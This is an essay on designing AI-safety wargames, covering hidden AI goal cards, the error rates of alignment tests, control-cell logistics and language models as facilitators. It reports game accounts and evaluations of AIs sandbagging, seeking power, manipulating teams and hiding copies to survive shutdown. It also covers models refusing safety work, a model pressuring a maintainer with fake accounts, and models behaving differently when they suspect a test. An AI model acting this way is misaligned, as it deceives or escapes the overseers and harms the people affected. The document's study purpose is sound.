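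Organisers could test the two explanations by having the facilitator ask about compliance in half the games and, in the other half, leaving any team that wanted to cheat to write the order unprompted. If cheating mostly disappeared when nobody asked, the question was probably causing it. Organisers could also ask in every game and vary only the strength of the inspections. If teams then cheated less under stricter inspections, the difference would be evidence about treaties, because every team had been asked the same question. Either test would need a lot of games. Organisers would need about 58 treaties of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the share of broken treaties from 75 to 50 per cent, and the study had only 43 games in total.

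Inspectors in an exercise should also make mistakes, as spies do. Suppose they visit four honest signatories each turn and wrongly accuse each one 10 per cent of the time. Each turn then has a 34 per cent chance of at least one false accusation, so a treaty could collapse while everyone was keeping it. An exercise can simulate this with one die per signatory, and an accused team then has to prove that it has no secret project.

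## How can an exercise hide what an AI really wants?

A lab accused of running a secret project can open its data centres to inspectors. If it is accused of having a misaligned model, one whose goals conflict with what its developers or users intend, it has no evidence as conclusive to offer. Its engineers can test the model and read the records of what it did, but they have to infer its goals from its behaviour. Organisers of an exercise can give players the same problem by writing the model's goals on one hidden card and deciding who may read it.

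### Who knows the answer?

One player can act as the AI and hold a card stating what it really wants, which only that player and the facilitator have seen. When the lab orders the AI to train its own replacement, the player has to decide whether to obey, object or do the job badly, and what to tell the safety team if they ask why. Everything else in the exercise can be open, with everyone in one room looking at the same map.

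The AI's player should decide what the model does, and the facilitator should decide what the lab's tests pick up. If the player controls both, a test measures only how well that person lies. Organisers also have to avoid revealing the goal on the AI's card through the rules. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* considers a rule for The Endgame under which everyone would probably know how the AI wins.

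Alternatively, the control cell keeps the card and no player acts as the AI. This suits exercises in which the players have no direct contact with the model, such as ministers who read about it in briefings. In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, for example, the players are senior US officials responding to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A control cell running something similar needs the agents' goal on its card, not just the word "misaligned", because it must decide what the agents do when the players cut the power or offer a deal. "Wants to keep running; harms people only if they try to switch it off" would be enough to start with. Players could then infer the goal from which machines the agents attack and which they leave alone.

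In Intelligence Rising, nobody knows until the end whether the most advanced kind of AI in the game is safe. When a team builds one, a dice roll called the safety check decides. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that several teams often build one on the last turn. Each team rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any of their systems is unsafe. Even when a treaty has held and nobody has cheated, the ending usually still depends on a roll.

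A die roll decides the system's disposition, so no clue given before the roll can be evidence of it. Suppose the system will be safe on a 3 or higher, a 67 per cent chance. If the facilitator tells the lab in round three that an early version passed a test, the chance is still 67 per cent, and it would be the same if the early version had failed. Delaying the launch after a failed test would be sensible for a real lab, but in this game the result gives the lab no reason to delay.

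A facilitator might reward a good test result by adding one to the final roll that decides whether the model is safe. That makes matters worse, because passing the test then makes the model more likely to be safe, when the test was only supposed to measure safety. The lab's best strategy would be to repeat the test until the model passes. Players can still learn something about the odds before the roll, for example by discovering that a rival has done no safety research, but they learn only about the rival's work, not about what its model wants.

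The facilitators include the final roll because, they write, we should all find it unacceptable to leave humanity's survival to dice. A player who has spent four hours on a treaty and then watches a die decide everything is likely to agree. But the roll doesn't suit an exercise about whether a lab can tell if its model is safe.

A small change would let the game do both. Before play, the facilitator secretly rolls a ten-sided die and writes down the result, which is the number of safety projects a team must finish for its system to be safe. A team that finishes eight has an 80 per cent chance of a safe system, the same as if it had rolled at the end. Because the result is set before the first turn, the team can also spend an action on a study that shows whether the number is above five.

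The designer also has to decide whether all the labs share the same number. Suppose three labs have each finished eight projects. If each lab has its own number, the chance that all three systems are safe is 51 per cent (0.8³). If they share one, the chance is 80 per cent, because either all three are safe or all three fail. Real labs use similar methods and would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real chance is likely to be somewhere in between. A shared number is better for most exercises because it gives rivals a reason to trade safety findings.

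### The AI Futures Project's exercise

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a player holds the secret of what the AI really wants. The exercise explores the same future as *AI 2027*, the project's scenario of very fast AI progress. According to the project's *About Us*, the team has run the exercise more than 30 times, with players who included researchers from the leading labs, congressional staff and journalists. It takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people.

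Play begins in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any human. China has stolen the model's weights and is running its own copy. The designers start there because they think it is the last point they can predict with any confidence. The session Omega Labs advertised in Montreal started later, in January 2028, with an AI that could work like a remote employee.

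Each turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. Besides the two governments, the company, the press and the AIs of the Montreal session, some runs have included Europe or a single player representing everyone who works on AI safety. The facilitator rules on contested actions and rolls dice only when the outcome is uncertain. The AI gets more capable every turn. Four hours allow about seven turns, so a lab that spends one on testing uses about a seventh of the exercise.

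Most runs end with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Every run includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a world war.

The project's description leaves out the rules for settling actions and the list of goals the AI can have. People who want to run the exercise, or have the project run it for them, fill in a form. One group of animal advocates ran it unchanged before writing their own version, so hosts evidently get enough material to run it.

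Players report that whoever plays the AI draws its goals from a range that includes aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. In one run, the AI was committed to its spec, the developer's document on how the model should behave. But it also tended to reward hack, which means chasing a high score in the short term instead of doing the job properly. The player who described this called it an optimistic mixture.

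The aligned goals matter most when players expect a rogue AI, as readers of *AI 2027* may well do. If the AI is always misaligned, returning players will know this before the game starts and can shut it off in turn 1 with no risk of being wrong. If some of the AIs are trustworthy, shutting one off becomes a risk, because a lab that shuts off an aligned model loses its best researcher and may lose the race to a less careful rival.

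An aligned card that is rarely drawn isn't enough to make players care about evidence. Suppose they think the AI is 90 per cent likely to be misaligned, and they run a test that catches 40 per cent of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of aligned ones. If the test finds nothing, their estimate should fall only to 85 per cent, which will hardly change what they do. An organiser who wants the evidence to matter should make the odds close to even, whatever he believes about real AI. Because he chose those odds, the share of games in which the AI turns out to be dangerous is not evidence about real AI.

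### What players say happened

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in a run with about a dozen people. He began by rolling dice to determine its values. The resulting AI was not evil, but it would choose its own preservation over doing right by humanity if the two conflicted. Such an AI could be helpful for months, because the conflict arises only when somebody threatens to replace it or switch it off. A safety team that never made such a threat would have little chance of distinguishing it from an AI that put humanity first.

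Adler also points out that he is not a superintelligence, so his plans were probably worse than a real one's would be. A human player is also limited to roughly human skill at keeping secrets, so if the other players see through him, that is weak evidence that they would see through a more capable AI.

In another run, which a commenter described secondhand, the Western side's AI was aligned, but the other players didn't know it. Whenever they tried to find out what it could do, the AI's player announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. The other Western players were horrified and assumed it was misaligned. After the game, the player explained that the AI had been ensuring a smooth transition to a world with AGI.

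In one game, every AI was misaligned, and they refused to build more capable successors because they doubted that they could control them. In another, an AI that shared its developers' stated values refused to improve its own capabilities until people it trusted were running the company. If aligned and misaligned AIs refuse equally often, the lab can't use a refusal to work out which kind it has. The lab has to ask the AI why it refused and what would change its mind, then check whether the answers fit what it does later.

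Real models have produced the same puzzle. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in safety-related work. A control cell could give the lab team that result almost unchanged and let the players argue about it.

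The AI in a third account was harder to catch. It wanted power but accepted some ethical limits on how to get it. The American labs ran safety tests, but they tested mainly for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would not have committed, so they missed the misalignment. The player who described the game added that good tests for power-seeking or persuasion hardly exist, because realistic settings for them are difficult to build.

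The AIs won that game easily. By then everyone important needed AI advisers, so persuasion was among the AIs' best tools, and they exploited every quarrel between the humans. An exercise can reproduce this by letting the AI's player send private advice to each team. Teams that compare notes may find that the same adviser has told each to distrust the other.

Players chose to tell these stories, and they are less likely to tell one about a game in which the tests worked. The stories show what can happen in a game, but nobody has published how often it does.

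### What is a clean test worth?

A safety team's tests should be fallible for the same reasons that a spy service's reports should be. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and the lab's test flags 40 per cent of misaligned models and, by mistake, 5 per cent of aligned ones. By the same arithmetic as for the spies' reports, an AI with one clean result has a 39 per cent chance of being misaligned (60 ÷ 155).

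The table gives the results for one test and for two. "Independent" means that, for either kind of model, the result of one test is unrelated to the result of the other.

| Results | Misaligned models, out of 100 | Aligned models, out of 100 | Chance the model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clean | 60 | 95 | 39% |
| Two clean, from independent tests | 36 | 90 | 29% |
| Two clean, from tests with the same blind spot | 60 | 95 | 39% |
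| One flag | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| One flag and one clean, from independent tests | 48 | 9.5 | 83% |

A single flag changes the estimate much more than a single clean result, because this test misses most real cases but seldom raises a false alarm. A lab that gets one of each should still be worried. If a team treats the two as cancelling out, that mistake is worth raising in the debrief.

The third row relies on the assumption that any model that passes one test will pass the other. The labs that looked for flagrant misconduct could have repeated their tests any number of times without learning anything about an AI that sought power while behaving politely. They needed a different kind of test, but they couldn't have known this from the clean results.

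Even when the tests are independent, the lab would need seven clean results in a row to bring the chance of misalignment below 5 per cent. At one test per turn, that would take an entire session of the AI Futures Project's exercise, so at some point the lab has to act with less certainty than it would like. An aligned model would also have a 30 per cent chance of triggering at least one false alarm in seven tests (1 − 0.95⁷).

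The facilitator can run the tests with a twenty-sided die, rolled out of sight. A test flags a misaligned model on a roll of 1 to 8 and an aligned one only on a 1. For tests that share a blind spot, the facilitator rolls once and uses the result for all of them. The control cell should decide before play which tests share one, and note this beside the AI's goals. The players should know roughly how often each test is wrong, but they should have to ask whether two tests check for the same thing. It also helps if they write down their estimate after each result, so that the debrief can compare it with the table.

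### Where could the error rates come from?

The 40 and 5 per cent figures are only illustrations. Better numbers are hard to choose because nobody knows for certain which real models are misaligned, so nobody can count how many a test misses. But researchers can count how often a particular model misbehaves in a particular kind of test, and UK AISI has done so in some detail.

UK AISI's work began with the July test in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people. Its *Incident Report* counts 10 runs with such behaviour out of 122 across several models. Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 in 43 runs, and the other models for one in 79. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

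In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether other models would do the same. Each scenario gave a model a cybersecurity challenge with a clear target. The researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. When it did not, they looked for the main reason in its written reasoning.

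| Model | Share of runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
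| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

On these figures, 40 per cent looks like a reasonable detection rate for a modest test. If a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of scenarios, and the scenarios are independent, a lab that runs ten has a 40 per cent chance of seeing it misbehave at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The same test would catch a model like Mythos 5 almost every time, one like Opus 4.8 57 per cent of the time, and one like Opus 5 only 10 per cent of the time. Because the detection rate depends so heavily on the model, a control cell should set the rate when it writes the AI's card. The cell could also let the lab spend more on a longer test, since a hundred scenarios would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a model like Opus 5.

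The two models at the bottom of the table both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be harmful or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 was mostly deterred by obstacles and might behave worse where an attack was easier. A lab team that asks only for the score would see the same clean result for both, so the facilitator should have a sentence about the reasons ready for any team that asks. The reasons are only moderately reliable, since they come from the model's own reasoning and Järviniemi and colleagues had no clear way to verify them.

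Asking the model directly takes little effort, but the institute's results suggest that this method should be assigned a low detection rate. The researchers took the record of Mythos 5's worst run and stopped it just before the attack. They then added facts to the model's notes that suggested or stated that the target was a real person with no part in the test. With about four facts added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with 16 added, it attacked every time it resumed the task. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

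Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The wording of the question mattered, because when the researchers asked only whether the person was real, just three models showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour. An exercise can reflect this by requiring the safety team to write out its exact question, instead of accepting "we interview the AI".

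A clean result should also count for less when the model suspects a test. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5 did, but they suspected much more often that researchers were testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. The researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from the models being better at guessing when they are being tested. In an exercise, the facilitator could halve the detection rate for a model that suspects a test. One clean result would then lower the chance of misalignment only from 50 to 46 per cent.

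An AI's suspicion that its situation is simulated can cast doubt on bad results too. In 89 per cent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have behaved differently on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat misconduct of this kind as important evidence, partly because some models also believe they are in a simulation when they are doing real work. In July, for example, Mythos 5 described a real person as a simulated one. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent may well be too low for a test in an obviously artificial setting. With a rate of 10 or 15 per cent, the lab's managers would have a more tempting excuse to ignore a flag.

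All of these tests involved cybersecurity challenges, so they are little help in setting rates for persuasion or for the patient pursuit of power. A control cell has to guess those rates and should choose low ones.

### A model that isn't hiding anything

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, probably in order to finish the task, whereas the goal cards in most of these stories are written for an AI that knows what it wants and chooses what to reveal. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found in Mythos 5's answers favoured the conclusion that its target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. When asked whether the target was real, it gave more of these arguments than any other model in the experiment. In situations where it answered that an attack would do harm, it often attacked anyway when it resumed the task.

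One person with one card will struggle to play an AI that is reckless without knowing it, because a player who knows about the recklessness will start hiding it. The organisers could split the role. A player would honestly answer the lab's questions from a card that lists the AI's values, all of them decent. The control cell would decide what the AI does during long tasks, using a second card that the player has not seen: "Finish the job. If a fact would force you to stop, find a reason to doubt it." The safety team would then get reassuring answers from a player who believed them.

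This AI should leave clues before it does anything serious. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. The control cell could put a similar paragraph in the lab's public report on turn 1, among a dozen routine ones, and see whether anyone remembers it when the AI breaks into somebody's network on turn 4.

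Players may also identify a dangerous AI but act too late to stop it. In a Washington exercise based on *AI 2027*, the AI went obviously rogue, and the players agreed to shut down AI internationally and unplug the servers. This took a few months of simulated time, and by then a very capable copy was hidden on a few computers elsewhere. Most of the players concluded that they had lost. The control cell therefore needs to track where copies of the model are as carefully as it tracks the model's goals.

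## What does secrecy cost to run?

Facilitators have to read orders and write reports while also tracking a model's goals and its hidden copies. In a closed exercise with n teams, the control cell receives n sets of orders each turn and sends n private reports and one public report. Any two teams can also plot together, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible private channels.

| Teams | Sets of orders per turn | Private reports per turn | Possible private channels | Time to write the private reports |
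|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 20 minutes |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 15 | 30 minutes |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 28 | 40 minutes |

The times assume that one facilitator spends five minutes on each report. With eight teams, writing the reports for one round would take 40 minutes, which is longer than one of Intelligence Rising's 30-minute rounds. Over six rounds, the private reports would take two hours with four teams and four hours with eight.

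Adding facilitators saves less time than one might hope. Suppose somebody needs ten minutes to enter eight teams' results in the master record, and nobody can start writing until that is done. If the writing takes five minutes per team, one facilitator needs 50 minutes a turn, two need 30 and four need 20. Going from four to eight saves only another five minutes.

Extra writers also make contradictions more likely. In the false pause, one facilitator might tell the Chinese government that the lab's data centre is running at full load while another tells the American government that its power use has fallen. Any two private reports can disagree, so eight teams give 28 pairs to check, compared with six for four teams. One person should keep the master record, and everyone else should write only from it.

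Players can start the next turn before the control cell has finished writing. War Room's *Back to the Basics in Wargaming*, an article from the US Army War College, describes an exercise in which one instructor immediately briefed the teams on the main results and the other instructors delivered a detailed report 30 to 60 minutes later. An AI exercise could give each team two sentences at the start of a turn and the rest halfway through. Real intelligence often arrives late too, so the delay would not seem artificial.

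Eight teams make 28 pairs, which is too many channels for anyone to listen to. Online, any two players can message each other, so a game with 12 players has 66 possible channels. This may be partly why the facilitators of Intelligence Rising found online games harder to follow. The control cell can instead add a line to the order form asking what the team told others and what it heard in return, which gives it only eight answers to read. Players will forget things, but they have little reason to lie to the facilitators.

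### Staff, time and rooms

One person can run a small closed exercise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report 43 games and list how many each of the three senior facilitators ran. Those counts add up to 54, so at least 32 games had only one of the three in charge. The groups usually had 8 to 12 players, apart from a few large conference games.

Finding a suitable facilitator is harder, because that person has to rule on the spot about AI research, company strategy and relations between great powers. An organiser who can't find one may need two or three specialists, who will take time to agree with each other.

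The game takes four to five hours, or about three in an abridged version, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that the designers had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it, but "it just doesn't work".

Secret orders take up the game master's scarce time, because a game master who is writing private reports can't be thinking about rulings. A commenter under *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* who had played both The Endgame and the AI Futures Project's exercise wanted accurate responses to creative strategies, but in both felt limited by the time the game master had for quick rulings. The Endgame took an hour and a half and the other exercise more than six hours, yet the player thought they had learned about as much from each. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a longer exercise won't necessarily teach more.

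Preparation can take as long as play. Briefing 12 players one at a time, as in some early role-plays, takes three to six hours. Full separation also needs a room for each team, one for the control cell and one for negotiations, so four teams need six rooms and eight teams need ten, while RAND's two-hour format needs one room.

Full-scale war games take far more time and staff. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they take from several months to more than a year to plan, last for days or weeks, and often need numerous control staff and note-takers. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, describe Global 21, the largest game in the Naval War College's history. More than 700 people took part over nine 20-hour days, and computer simulations were central to deciding the results. Most of that effort went into the game's size and detail, so it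 is a poor guide to what secrecy alone requires. An organiser with one facilitator and an afternoon can still include secrets, but probably can't manage separate ones for eight teams.

### What goes wrong

*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) lists ways in which professional war games fail. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, and the Naval War College compiled the list from the writers' own experience and a standard textbook on game design. It therefore shows what can go wrong, but not how often.

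Secrets can leak through the way a game runs. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who played NAVTAG, a computerised training game, with his radars switched off. When the computer changed from two-minute turns to 30-second turns, he knew missiles were coming, so he switched on his radars and fired at them. A control cell can give away as much by calling a break only when something dramatic happens, so reports should go out at fixed times, including in quiet turns.

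If a team reads another team's report by mistake, the facilitators can't make the readers forget it. They should turn the mistake into an event in the simulated world, such as a misdirected email, and record what the team now knows. The team whose secret leaked should get a chance to notice the leak.

Players' questions can leak secrets too. In the Army War College's exercise, players kept asking questions such as how far an aircraft carrier can travel in 72 hours. If a team in a shared room asks how long it takes to copy a model's weights, everyone will suspect that it is planning a theft. A printed fact sheet lets players plan without asking, and it saves the facilitators from answering the same question repeatedly.

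Contradictory reports do the most damage when players mistake them for clues. A facilitator who finds one should correct it at once for every team that received the wrong version. The message needs a heading reserved for corrections, such as "Correction from control", so the players know that nobody in the simulated world was lying. Weuve and colleagues also warn against undocumented "hand waving" by controllers, because it can distort later accounts of the game. In a closed exercise it can also cause trouble during play, because a facilitator in another room will not have heard the improvised ruling and may write a conflicting report.

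Weuve and colleagues write that bored players tend to get into mischief and take others with them. The attempted coup in The Endgame fits that description. Secrecy makes boredom worse because an idle team can't watch the others play. If a team won't have a real decision every turn, the control cell should play that team. Cutting eight teams to seven removes one private report a turn and seven channels between teams. Teams waiting for results can write down what they think their rivals are doing, and the facilitators can compare these guesses with the master record in the debrief.

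Facilitators can also forget a secret action, and the other teams can't remind them because they never knew about it. Players who don't learn whether an action had any effect may decide that their choices don't matter. Unfinished actions build up quickly. If each of eight teams starts one secret action a turn, and each action lasts three turns, the facilitators have 24 in progress from turn 3. The master record should therefore list the turn when each secret order's result is due, and the team should hear something that turn, even if only "Your agents have not reported."

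### Language models as control staff

Much of the control cell's work is writing, which language models do quickly. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), by a wargaming practitioner, says it is now fairly normal for AI to write scenario events, take notes and help with adjudication. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026) says a person should still judge the mood in the room and make the final ruling.

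The CIA and IQT, a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, have used AI in games they designed together. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes software in which language models can play characters, invent events in response to players' moves and evaluate outcomes. In April 2025, six people used it to plan a response to a geopolitical crisis, each with an AI assistant. Respondents rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters said the assistant had helped them or their team. Probably only four people answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number.

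The players were all working on the same problem, so the game did not test whether Snow Globe could keep one team's secrets from another. People still had to design the assistants' personalities, choose the underlying model and write a guide with sample prompts. Long answers seemed to put players off, which matters for private reports too, because a team with 30 minutes for a turn can't spend ten of them reading.

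The Army War College gave its models more of the control cell's job. In the 2026 academic year, a few seminars played Pacific Strategy, a three-day exercise about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Instructors gave a language model the scenario book, each team's private instructions and the plans the teams submitted each turn. The model looked for places where the plans conflicted, recommended outcomes and helped write intelligence reports.

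The instructors decided the results of major battles themselves, and the model estimated the losses. They also edited out invented facts and changed some outcomes so that students would face particular problems, such as recovering a disabled ship. The faculty involved judged the exercise a success. The detailed reports still took up to an hour, though, and the article does not compare this with doing the same work by hand. The first AI tool kept freezing and losing information, so the instructors moved to commercial models, often through their own paid accounts. They worried that the plans, though unclassified, might reveal how American officers think.

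In this first trial, the instructors let the model choose its own criteria for recommending outcomes. *Thumb on the scale* found that such freedom makes rulings less repeatable. Two models each ruled more than once on its logged orders, with the same dice rolls. A second run by the same model changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes when a rulebook set the odds and the model could only adjust them, compared with 14 to 16 per cent when the model set the odds itself. With 42 orders in each game, a second run would change one to three outcomes under the rulebook and about six without it.

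The test doesn't show which rulings were right, and it didn't include a human facilitator for comparison. But repeatability matters more in a closed exercise, because the other teams never see a secret ruling and can't object to it. The overall success rate won't reveal the problem either. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, but the number of successes rose by only eight.

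*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game at George Mason University in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 defence attachés and other military representatives from NATO countries. ChatGPT kept up steady pressure over five turns, and its moves divided the allies over how firmly to respond. Experts on Russia found it more measured than the Kremlin.

A gamemaster checked each of the model's moves for obvious errors, but some got through. The model offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland, and it justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" with a treaty that does not provide for one. The Latvian attaché noticed the second mistake. A newer model would probably make fewer such errors, but any that remained would be especially confusing in a closed exercise, where players could mistake a strange gas deal for deliberate deception.

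Wolfe recommends a proper fact-check before players see the AI's moves. She also wants the AI to pursue an objective that the gamemaster can see throughout, and to list the alternatives it rejected each turn. This would make it easier to judge whether the AI's moves served a purpose, but the gamemaster would have another document to read every turn.

The AI Futures Project wants to do without a facilitator. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, its call for a developer, proposes an online version in which language models could play the other characters. The project hopes that millions of people will eventually play. That is a clear reason to automate, because at 14 players a session, even one million people would need more than 71,000 sessions of the present exercise.

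This is only a plan. A game with one human player would at least avoid leaks between human teams. But if the model playing the president could also see the lab's secrets, the president might order an investigation based on information that nobody in the president's position would have. The player would then get a false impression of how quickly governments notice things.

### Can one model keep every team's secrets?

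*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), a study from outside wargaming, tested models by giving them a whole scene and asking them to speak as one character in it. In one example, a character who knows no Spanish hears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. When a companion asks what they said, the model should say that it doesn't know, but one model mentioned the mirror and the warehouse.

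Zhang ran every scene in two versions with different hidden facts, so that lucky guesses would cancel out. After this correction for guessing, eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, revealed things their character could not have heard 72 per cent of the time. In a second set of scenes, the rate for private messages the character could not read was also 72 per cent. Most of the models answered correctly when asked what the character could perceive, so the leaks were not usually due to misunderstanding the limit. Adding a rule that the character knew only what it could perceive and understand lowered the leak rate by about 20 percentage points, from more than 80 per cent.

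Five of the six proprietary models, which companies offer through their own services, did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 leaked no more than about 1 per cent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked in 26 per cent of cases when the scene listed only which languages the character knew. But Zhang did not test these models on private messages. Good results could also depend on the prompt's layout. When Zhang changed several layout features at once, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from never leaking to leaking in 21 per cent of cases. An organiser who tidies up the prompt template after testing a model should test the model again.

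If a model leaks something in only one report out of a hundred, independently each time, an exercise with four teams and six turns (24 reports) has a 21 per cent chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.99²⁴). With eight teams, the chance is 38 per cent. Zhang's characters usually faced a direct question about the hidden fact, so routine reports may leak less often.

A model can also act on a secret without mentioning it. Zhang asked four open-weight models where their character would search for a hidden object. Moving the object to one of two places made the models 49 to 63 percentage points more likely to choose that place. In an AI exercise, a model playing a rival government might keep sending its spies to the right data centre, and players would probably attribute this to good intelligence work.

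Models can also leak secrets when they explain their reasoning. *SocialGym* (2026) tested models in games with hidden roles and secrets, including one in which most players know a secret word and try to identify the player who doesn't. Even the strongest models often revealed the word when they justified their suspicions, by showing how the other players' clues fitted it. A model that tells a team why its intrusion failed could make the same mistake. If it says "The lab moved its logs to a second network last week", the team learns where to look next.

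A model can hint at a secret in longer writing without stating it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a story. The word never appeared, but a model whose word was "violin" described a slender stringed instrument. A model then read two stories and had to pick the one that matched a given word. For five of the seven writers, it was right 64 to 79 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. When Holtzman and West told the writers to avoid anything associated with the word, most avoided it so strongly that the avoidance was detectable.

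A model that has been told what happened at the Dutch port might therefore fill an unrelated news bulletin with cranes and harbours. Players may not notice, but an AI assistant might if they asked it to look for patterns. Short jokes showed no leakage, and most models' five-paragraph essays showed little, so brief reports in a fixed format are probably safer than atmospheric ones. Holtzman and West used models from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may leak less.

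Public statements are harder still, because the writer has to tell some readers more than others. *SNEAK* (2026) asked models to hint at a secret word so that an ally would understand and an observer would not. The models informed the ally well but gave away too much to the observer, and they did worse than people overall.

The safest solution is to keep the secret out of the model's input. When Zhang gave the open-weight models only what their character could observe, leaks fell from 61 per cent to zero, and the characters still passed on what they were allowed to know. Asking a model to do the filtering worked much less well. In a test on six models, it made characters far less likely to use private messages they were entitled to read. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) also relied on software to separate what each AI player knew.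 In one set of 200 nine-player games, the models made 11,724 decisions and no hidden role got past the software's checks. A private report in free prose would be harder to screen than the standard game moves in those games.

Separating each team's information also makes it safer to use a private model. The Army War College's instructors want a model on a closed network so that their plans stay private. Open-weight models are the easiest to run that way, but in Zhang's tests they were much worse at keeping one character's secrets from another. If each request contains only one team's information, the model has no access to another team's secrets and can't leak them.

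The master record for the false pause already has a column for who knows each fact, so a spreadsheet could select each team's rows. But the facilitators would first have to split some rows. One row records both that the lab announced a pause, which every team heard, and that the announcement was false, which only the lab knew. Giving every team that row would expose the lie. With one fact in each row, a fresh session of the model could write each team's report from that team's rows alone.

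Someone still has to see everything to rule on an intrusion. That person, or a separate model, should write results only to the master record, never directly to the players. A facilitator should then check each finished report against the record. If a check takes two minutes, eight reports take 16 minutes of the facilitator's time instead of 40. The facilitator can use the other 24 minutes to decide who could have noticed each event, since the filter will pass on any mistake in that column of the record.

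## Does hiding information change what players do?

Players who know a secret decide differently from players who don't. For example, a government that knows its lab is still training a model won't praise the lab for pausing. But if players in an open exercise can ignore what their characters wouldn't know, an organiser will get much the same decisions without separate rooms and private reports.

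No published study seems to have run the same AI crisis exercise both with and without hidden information. RAND's players disagreed about how to respond to an attack by an unknown culprit, but RAND had no second group that knew who the culprit was. The evidence comes from experiments and mathematical models that address related questions.

### What one private slide can do

The closest thing to a controlled experiment is the International Crisis Wargame. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran it twelve times with 580 people in 115 teams, and reported the results in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Most players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. Each team of four to six played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour.

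Every team had the same map, forces and general briefing. The organisers then gave each team two slides about the networks that control nuclear weapons. One slide covered whether the team could hack the neighbour's network to stop a nuclear launch, and the other covered whether the neighbour could do the same to the team. The organisers randomly assigned teams to four groups, which had both the hack and the weakness, only the hack, only the weakness, or neither.

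The teams wrote plans for two scenarios. In the first, the neighbour takes over a disputed region. In the second, it invades and considers being the first to use nuclear weapons.

| What the slides gave the team | Put nuclear forces on alert, scenario 1 | Used the hack, scenario 2 | Used nuclear weapons, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Hack only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
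| Weakness only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

Only teams with the hack used nuclear weapons. At most about ten teams used them, but if half of all teams had the hack, the probability that all the users would be in that half by chance is well under 1 per cent. The difference in alerts is much weaker evidence. With about 57 teams in each group, a gap of that size would appear by chance roughly one time in five.

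The two slides described the hack and the weakness in nearly the same uncertain language, yet players trusted their own hack more than they feared their neighbour's. In the second scenario, more than 30 per cent of the teams without a hack wrote one into their plans anyway. Many players who had only the weakness said it made them more cautious about nuclear weapons, because they doubted their own would work. Some teams responded more dangerously, by letting junior commanders or automatic systems launch the weapons.

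An AI exercise could easily copy this design. One government might read on its card that its spies can probably get into a rival lab's network, while another reads that its own lab is probably vulnerable to intrusion by a rival. If the result carries over, the first government will be bolder than its evidence justifies. The second may be more cautious, or may hand its defences to an AI that can react faster than its staff.

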